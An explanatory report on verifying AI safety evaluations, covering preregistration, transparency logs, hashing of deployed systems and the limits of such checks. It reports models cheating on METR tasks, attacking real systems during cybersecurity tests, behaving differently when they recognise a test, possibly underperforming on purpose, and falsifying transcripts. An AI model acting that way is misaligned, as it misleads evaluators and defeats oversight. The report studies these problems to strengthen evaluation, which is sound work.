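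An evaluator can go further by registering a test of a model that doesn't exist yet. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their method on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. They later ran the method on six models released after that date and treated only the first as the confirmatory test. Nobody could have tried the method on those models beforehand and adjusted it to suit them. A safety institute could similarly promise to test each developer's next flagship model and publish the result whatever it is.

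Plans sometimes contain mistakes, and a rule against changing them would preserve bad measurements. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting information, researchers froze the system, data, scorer and hypotheses and ran each test once. They later found that their rule for matching answers had been too lenient, so they stopped using the first results as evidence. For another test, they registered additional scoring before reading any outputs and kept the original measures alongside it. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) similarly propose that if the organisers of a competition between models find a scoring bug, they disclose it, fix it and re-run every entry.

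### Runs that crash or stop early

A plan for three runs is easy to evade if only finished runs count. A developer can watch the answers arrive, stop a run that is going badly and blame the server. Suppose the model's true refusal rate is 90% and the developer abandons any run with fewer than 225 refusals in the first 250 prompts. The developer then needs about two starts for each finished run, and the finished runs average 90.7%. Raising the cutoff to 231 refusals increases this to about eight starts per finished run and an average of 91.6%.

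*Verifiable Evals*, an open-source tool for producing signed evaluation records, doesn't close this gap. If an error interrupts a test that uses its logging software, the software doesn't complete the record. This is a sensible way to prevent anyone from mistaking a partial run for a full one, but an evaluator could also use it to hide an unfavourable run.

A better system would make two entries for each run. The evaluator would log the start before sending the first prompt, and later log either the result or the reason for stopping, so a start with no matching end would be visible. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate computer screens, includes some of the details these entries would need, such as the number of retries and a code for each type of failure.

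*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for auditing claims that an AI agent has made a discovery. The protocol sets an error budget, the total chance of a false pass, before the work begins. Every audit that starts uses up part of this budget, even if it never finishes. In the safety example, a developer that plans up to ten attempts and wants a total error of 5% could allow 0.5% for each. Its score would then have to beat the required level by about 3.5 points, instead of the 2.2 needed if it planned only one attempt.

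They also applied a strict rule to missing data in their own trials. One audit needed 60 pairs of runs, but they could analyse only 59, so they recorded the result as inconclusive. The missing pair probably would not have changed the answer, but letting the evaluator decide which gaps are harmless would bring back the original problem. Their trials were all local, and no independent authority has issued a certificate under the protocol.

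### How a transparency log works

Someone has to keep these entries where the developer can't remove them. A transparency log does this with a Merkle tree, a structure in which one hash depends on every entry. Suppose a log has four entries:

- A: run 1 started
- B: run 1 finished, 441 refusals
- C: run 2 started
- D: run 2 finished, 450 refusals

The log's operator builds the tree from the bottom up. As before, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings.

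1. The operator hashes each entry to get a = H(0 ‖ A), b = H(0 ‖ B), c = H(0 ‖ C) and d = H(0 ‖ D).
2. It hashes them in pairs to get ab = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b) and cd = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair as an entry.
3. It hashes the two pairs together to get the root, H(1 ‖ ab ‖ cd).
4. It signs and publishes a checkpoint, which contains the root and the number of entries.

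An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that B is there, the operator supplies a and cd. The verifier hashes B to get b, combines a and b to get ab, and combines that with cd. If the result matches the published root, B is in the log. The verifier doesn't need to see the other entries, and doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. According to *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, a proof for a log of 80 million events is only about 3 kilobytes.

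A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the operator published a checkpoint after the first run, when the log contained only A and B and its root was ab. To prove that the four-entry log continues the old one, the operator supplies cd. The verifier combines the old root with cd and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator had changed 441 to 451 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different value in place of ab, and the operator could not find a cd that combined with the old root to give the new one.

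The operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing a regulator the one with both runs and the public the one with only the better run. Each version would pass its own consistency checks. Independent witnesses prevent this split view. Each witness signs a new checkpoint only if it is consistent with the last one it saw, as the specification *tlog cosignature* describes, and users accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

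If N of M witnesses must sign, any two sets of signers share at least 2N − M witnesses. If four of five must sign, the operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses to maintain two versions of the log. Rival developers, evaluators and government institutes would make good witnesses because they are unlikely to help one another hide a result. They don't have to read the entries, which can be hashes of confidential files. But this means they don't check whether the entries are true, as transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* points out.

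### Runs that nobody entered

A transparency log can reveal that an entry was deleted or altered, but not that the developer never entered a run. It also can't show that an entry is accurate. Allen and colleagues make the same point about blockchains, arguing that recording a model's answer to a query does little to establish that the answer is trustworthy.

Transparency logs first became common for the certificates that identify websites. Browsers can reject a certificate that isn't in a log, and regulators could similarly refuse to accept any safety result without a logged plan and start entry. However, a developer that has the prompts can still run the test in private, discard the model versions that fail and register a test only for the one it knows will pass. At temperature zero, or with a known seed, the official score will be almost the same as the private one.

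To prevent rehearsals, someone other than the developer has to hold the questions. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, generates its 1,200 hidden questions from a secret key. Developers can run a practice set themselves, but have to ask the benchmark's researchers to run the hidden set, so the researchers know how many times they have tested each model. A safety evaluator could add a log to this arrangement and release the key to an enclave only after receiving an inclusion proof for the run's start entry. If someone then switched off the enclave before the run finished, the log would contain a start entry without a result.

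The developer could still practise on similar questions that it wrote itself. This is much less of a problem, because if the chosen version did well on those questions by luck, that luck would not carry over to the official score.

### Keeping a test secret without letting it change

An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can publish a cryptographic commitment to them and to the grading program before the test, then disclose both afterwards. Cruz and Aji propose publishing the hash of an encrypted archive before evaluating any model and releasing all the questions after the event.

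An evaluator should not publish 500 requests for dangerous help, but it could show them to a government institute. It could also build a Merkle tree from the prompts and publish only the root. Reviewers could then inspect 20 randomly chosen prompts, each with an inclusion proof of about nine hashes, without seeing the other 480. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar check for its PeerBench platform. Reviewers would see small random parts of each live test as images, which are harder to copy than text.

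Even after a commitment prevents the evaluator from changing the questions, the developer can still learn them, because testing a closed model through its API sends every prompt to the developer's servers. Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the questions out of their training data, but this works only if the developer chooses to use it. *GUIGuard-Bench*'s rules allow private tests only on services that promise not to keep the data. An outsider can't check such a promise, so the evaluator should assume that the developer has the questions unless an enclave kept them hidden.

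Wohnig and colleagues recognise that testing one model can spoil the test for the developer's next one. They would run each model once on each test, then retire and publish older tests as new ones arrive. Replacing only some of the questions leaves a large loophole, though. Suppose an evaluator replaces 100 of the 500 prompts before testing a developer's next model. If the developer has trained that model to refuse the 400 old prompts, and it refuses 80% of the new ones, it will score

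(400 + 80) / 500 = 96%.

The evaluator should therefore report scores on the new prompts separately. A score of 100% on the old prompts and 80% on the new ones would be strong evidence of contamination. Cruz and Aji cite a real case in which researchers wrote a new version of a popular mathematics test and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%.

Replacing the whole test is safer but makes results harder to compare over time. Even if two sets of 500 prompts are equally difficult, the difference between a model's scores on them will have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Wohnig and colleagues suggest testing all registered models together on the same new questions, which makes the comparison fair within each group but forces developers to wait for the next date. Software can also generate new questions. If *MedPhysBench*'s questions leak, its researchers can choose a new key and generate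 a new set. This works well for calculations, where changing the numbers changes the answer. Dangerous requests are harder to vary, because a model trained to refuse one wording may also refuse a slightly different one.

### What can change after the test

Even a complete record of every run covers only the system the evaluator tested. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one available through the provider's API. A published hash of the weights can help detect some later changes, but not all of them.

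| Change after the test | Possible effect on safety | Does the hash of the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Can remove safeguards | Yes, unless the developer stores the changes in a separate adapter file |
| Quantisation | Usually small, but unmeasured for rare behaviour | Yes, unless the software rounds the weights as it loads them |
| Silent update to a new version | Unpredictable | Yes, but users notice only if they can see the hash of the model in use |
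| New system prompt | Can make the model more or less cautious | No |
| Changes to filters on prompts or answers | Can let through answers that the test counted as blocked | No |
| New tools, such as web search | Can supply knowledge or abilities that the model lacked | No |

To cover the rest, the developer would have to hash the whole system. It could list every component that affects an answer: the weights and any adapters, their precision, the software that splits text into tokens, the serving software, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the filters and their thresholds, the tools and their permissions, and the rules for routing requests to models. It would hash each component separately and then hash the list. Outsiders could then see which component had changed, even if its contents were secret.

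*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a small version of this for judging funding applications. An enclave attests to the model, the marking criteria and the prompt, and anyone with the approved list can check that they match it. A commercial chatbot would be harder to cover. If its system prompt contained today's date, the hash would change every day unless the developer hashed a template and declared the date as a permitted variable. For a web search tool, the list could fix only the software and its permissions, because nobody can hash in advance the pages it will retrieve.

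A list of hashes also needs a link to the answers people receive, because otherwise a developer could publish the correct list and run something else. The inference protocol in Attestable Audits provides this link for the model, and challenge proofs provide a weaker one.

Developers and evaluators would also have to agree on which changes require a new test, since a hash changes as much for a corrected typo as for a new model. Project VAIL's *VAIL Use Case*, a post by a group promoting verifiable evaluation, takes the strict position that any change to the weights or inputs requires new results and a new proof. This is affordable for a small automated test, since running the 500 prompts weekly for a year would cost about $3 at the GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-weight model. A more serious problem is that each run through an ordinary API shows the developer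 the prompts again, so frequent testing requires either a large supply of new questions or an enclave.

### Signing schemes already in use

Websites have used these methods for years. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is drafting a new kind of certificate based on the same trees and on signatures from independent parties (*Merkle Tree Certificates*, 2026).

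Sigstore, a system for software developers, combines signatures with a public log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI, concludes from Sigstore that signatures are useful in practice only if people can establish who owns the keys and monitor a public record of how they are used. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a log that would follow an AI model from its training data through each later change. Companies would sign a description of every dataset, model and processing step, and users could trace a deployed model back to its origins. An evaluation result could be added to the log as another signed step.

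The tools for evaluation results are much less mature. *Verifiable Evals* is at version 0.1.0, and its main demonstration is a small model that answered 11 of 12 mathematics questions correctly. Each record contains the prompts, answers, scores, settings and a signature, and the user can add the record's hash to a Merkle log. The tool ranks results first by how verifiable they are and then by accuracy, so a reproduced score of 70% would appear above an unsigned claim of 95%.

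The ranking can give too much credit. Large models rarely reproduce their answers exactly, so the documentation recommends saving the answers and replaying them. A replay confirms that the grading was correct, but not that the model wrote the saved answers. The documentation also claims that the tool protects against cherry-picked settings, because the signed record includes the settings used. Readers can see which settings produced the published score, but not how many others the evaluator tried.

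*Verifiable Evals* doesn't establish who owns a signing key, and it lists witness signatures as a future feature. Transparency.dev says witnesses can serve almost any log because they check only that the log is consistent, so an evaluation log could use witnesses that already sign other logs. It would also need people who understand AI testing to read the entries and ask about every run that started but never finished.

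## What a correctly executed evaluation can still get wrong

A verifier may be able to confirm all four parts of an evaluation claim, but developers usually publish such a claim to argue that the model is safe enough to release. No verification method can show that an evaluation is valid, meaning that its procedure measures safety, because these methods only check that the procedure was executed as stated. If the 500 dangerous requests were so crude that almost any model would refuse them, a re-run would still give 90%, an enclave would still sign that result, and a zero-knowledge proof would still show that the arithmetic was correct.

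### One set of runs with three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

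METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives over 270 hours. The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while the highest would make it more than 20 times better.

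The result is so sensitive because success rates can fall slowly as tasks get longer. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. If a model's success rate fell by 5 percentage points with each doubling, counting another 23% of its attempts as successes would move the task length at which it succeeds half the time that far.

Preregistration would have committed METR to one scoring rule, but it would not have made the answer reliable. METR could have registered its usual rule, run the test in an enclave and published a fully verified figure of 11.3 hours, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A verifier who checked only METR's runs would have missed most of the evidence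 for that conclusion.

### Tests that reject correct answers

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and edits the code, and it solves the problem if its code passes tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

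In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem's description covered a single bug, but its tests also checked fixes for two others.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

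Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. Its written reasoning on one of them included details of a later software release that the problem didn't mention. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce specific details of some problems or their solutions. Bad tests could therefore lower a score while leaked answers raised it, and nobody could tell from the total how far the errors cancelled out.

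Runs of SWE-bench Verified are fairly easy to verify, since the answers are code and anyone can rerun the tests. But some of the tests reject correct solutions, and every verifier who reran them would get the same wrong result. These errors remained even though three experts had checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed. Rejecting correct answers would be more dangerous in a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, because it would make the model look safer than it is.

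### Test environments that differed from the plan

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), UK AISI's *Incident Report*, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe different faults.

| Who disclosed it | Intended set-up | What was different | False part of the claim |
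|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A simulation with no internet access | The internet was connected by mistake | The procedure, P |
| UK AISI | A solvable challenge, with internet access | In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible within the rules | The test, D, in those runs |
| OpenAI | Isolated agents working independently | Agents reached the internet and helped one another | The procedure, P, and any result, R, that treated the runs as independent |

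Anthropic's tests came from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. The model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one test the fictional company's name unintentionally matched a real domain. Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

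Many verification methods would have missed the open connection. A re-run would have confirmed that the model wrote its commands, and an attestation or proof would have confirmed its weights. To catch the fault, the parties would have needed a written plan that ruled out internet access, and they would have had to check the live network against that plan. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and Irregular now plans to document each test's assumptions and settings with its customers. If both sides sign the same description, a verifier at least knows what to check.

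UK AISI deliberately used an open connection and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so a verifier would have found both as planned. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The faulty prompts don't fully explain these actions, because some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the task. Agents also left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. Adding more runs therefore reduces uncertainty less than it seems to, as does adding evaluators who share an error.

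A genuine transcript can still support the wrong conclusion. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after repeating parts of the runs with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. One model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, which Anthropic had seen as a hopeful sign, but in most of the repeats it kept attacking. Authenticating the original transcript would not have revealed that the good behaviour was probably luck.

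### How hard the evaluator tried

A test of dangerous capabilities aims to find the most a model can do, so how much a low score tells us depends on how hard the evaluator tried. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who tries once will probably see a failure, but one who tries 64 times has a 96% chance of seeing at least one success. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. A hundred failures in a row lower that limit to 3%, but only for the prompts and tools the evaluator used, and someone with better prompts might succeed quickly.

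Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. SecureBio had unusually little time with Astra, four days, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Irregular typically has to return results within 48 to 72 hours. A low score from such a test can be honest and still reflect the short deadline more than the model's capabilities.

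For a verifier to judge the effort, the evaluator would have to record at least the following.

- The time spent, the expertise of the staff, and their access to the model's written reasoning or to a version without safeguards.
- Every prompt, tool and setting tried, including those that the evaluator abandoned.
- The number of attempts at each task and the limit on tokens per attempt.
- The score at each level of effort. If it was still rising when the work ended, the model can probably do more.
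- The cause of each failure, such as a refusal, a broken tool, an exhausted token limit or a wrong answer.
- The score that a skilled person, or a model known to have the capability, got with the same set-up.

Attested hardware and a transparency log could confirm the number of attempts and tokens, but not whether the prompts were good. A developer that wanted a low score could use millions of tokens on poor prompts, so someone who knows the subject has to read the record.

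The right amount of access also depends on what the score is for. UK AISI turns off filters to measure a model's full capability, while a test of the product customers use should leave them on. The 450 refusals in the running example measure the model's willingness to help, not how much help it could give someone who got past its safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Let a be the share of test prompts on which this happens and b the share of similar prompts in ordinary use. If the refusal rate is r₁ when the model recognises a test and r₀ when it doesn't, the measured and real rates are

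R_test = a r₁ + (1 − a) r₀ and R_use = b r₁ + (1 − b) r₀,

and the difference between them is (a − b)(r₁ − r₀). Suppose the model suspects a test on 80% of the evaluator's prompts but only 10% of users' prompts, and refuses 95% of the time when it does and 70% when it doesn't. It will score the published 90% in the test and refuse only 72.5% of the same kind of request in use.

An attestation can't reveal this gap because the same weights produced both sets of answers, so the hash matches and the outputs are authentic. Attestation can detect the mismatch when a server switches models for evaluators, but here the only difference is in how one model responds to its input.

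OpenAI has published some of the most detailed measurements of whether models recognise tests. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real use of the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. These figures may understate how often the models suspected a test, since models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

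The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. Their guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed it correctly, but only 22.8% when they thought it was testing whether they would resist malicious instructions. The study covers only six models, and its cases are only approximately matched, but it shows that awareness of being tested can bias a safety score in either direction, so an evaluator can't correct for it by lowering every score.

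Other evidence suggests that the problem is growing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which it calls very tentative, that gave two versions of an Anthropic model a task on which both often cheated. Adding a line that described the task as a test of behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. According to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari), Anthropic's own risk report accepts that models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect, and adds that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities.

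OpenAI has found that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. If an evaluator fixes a test in advance so that others can verify it was run, the test may become less valid with each new model.

A clean result can be a reason to worry. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR would want to know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

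### How far evaluators trust their own results

Evaluators themselves are cautious about what their results show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results are less accurate for systems of several agents than for single models, because there are more sources of variation. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, writing about models that recognise tests, said that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

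Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a set of 500 simulations would have at most a 5% chance of including even one. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misconduct this severe. It describes building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem. The company has since added tests for these behaviours, but expects that other gaps remain.

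None of these evaluators concludes that testing is useless. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers the results among the best evidence available on model safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue long-term goals beyond their present task. That conclusion covers only one kind of behaviour, so it is much narrower than a finding that a model is safe.

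### What a seal on a weak test is worth

The best argument for verifying an imperfect test is that critics need to know exactly what the evaluator did. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it had the problems, the tests and the models' answers. METR could calculate three time horizons because it had records of how the model got each result. Anthropic corrected its first diagnosis by going back to stored transcripts. Commitments to the test and the answers also let critics confirm that they are examining the originals.

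The record of an evaluation can itself be false. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

Some methods also hide the information critics need to find flaws in a test. Attestable Audits releases only one aggregate score, and a zero-knowledge proof can keep every prompt and answer secret. If OpenAI had published only that kind of evidence for SWE-bench Verified, outsiders could not have discovered that the tests rejected correct code. When a test is secret, reviewers who inspect the prompts in confidence should also read a sample of the answers and publish their opinion of the test alongside the score.

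Without such a review, a cryptographic seal could give a weak test more authority than it deserves. Most readers can't judge the cryptography or the test, and may take "verified" to mean "safe". METR tried to prevent a similar misunderstanding of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". A signed statement would include such a warning only if someone wrote it in.

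Verification could also influence which tests people choose. Short, automatically graded tests are the easiest to verify, so if regulators accept only verified results, developers will have a reason to use them, even though the attacks of 2026 were discovered in long tests.
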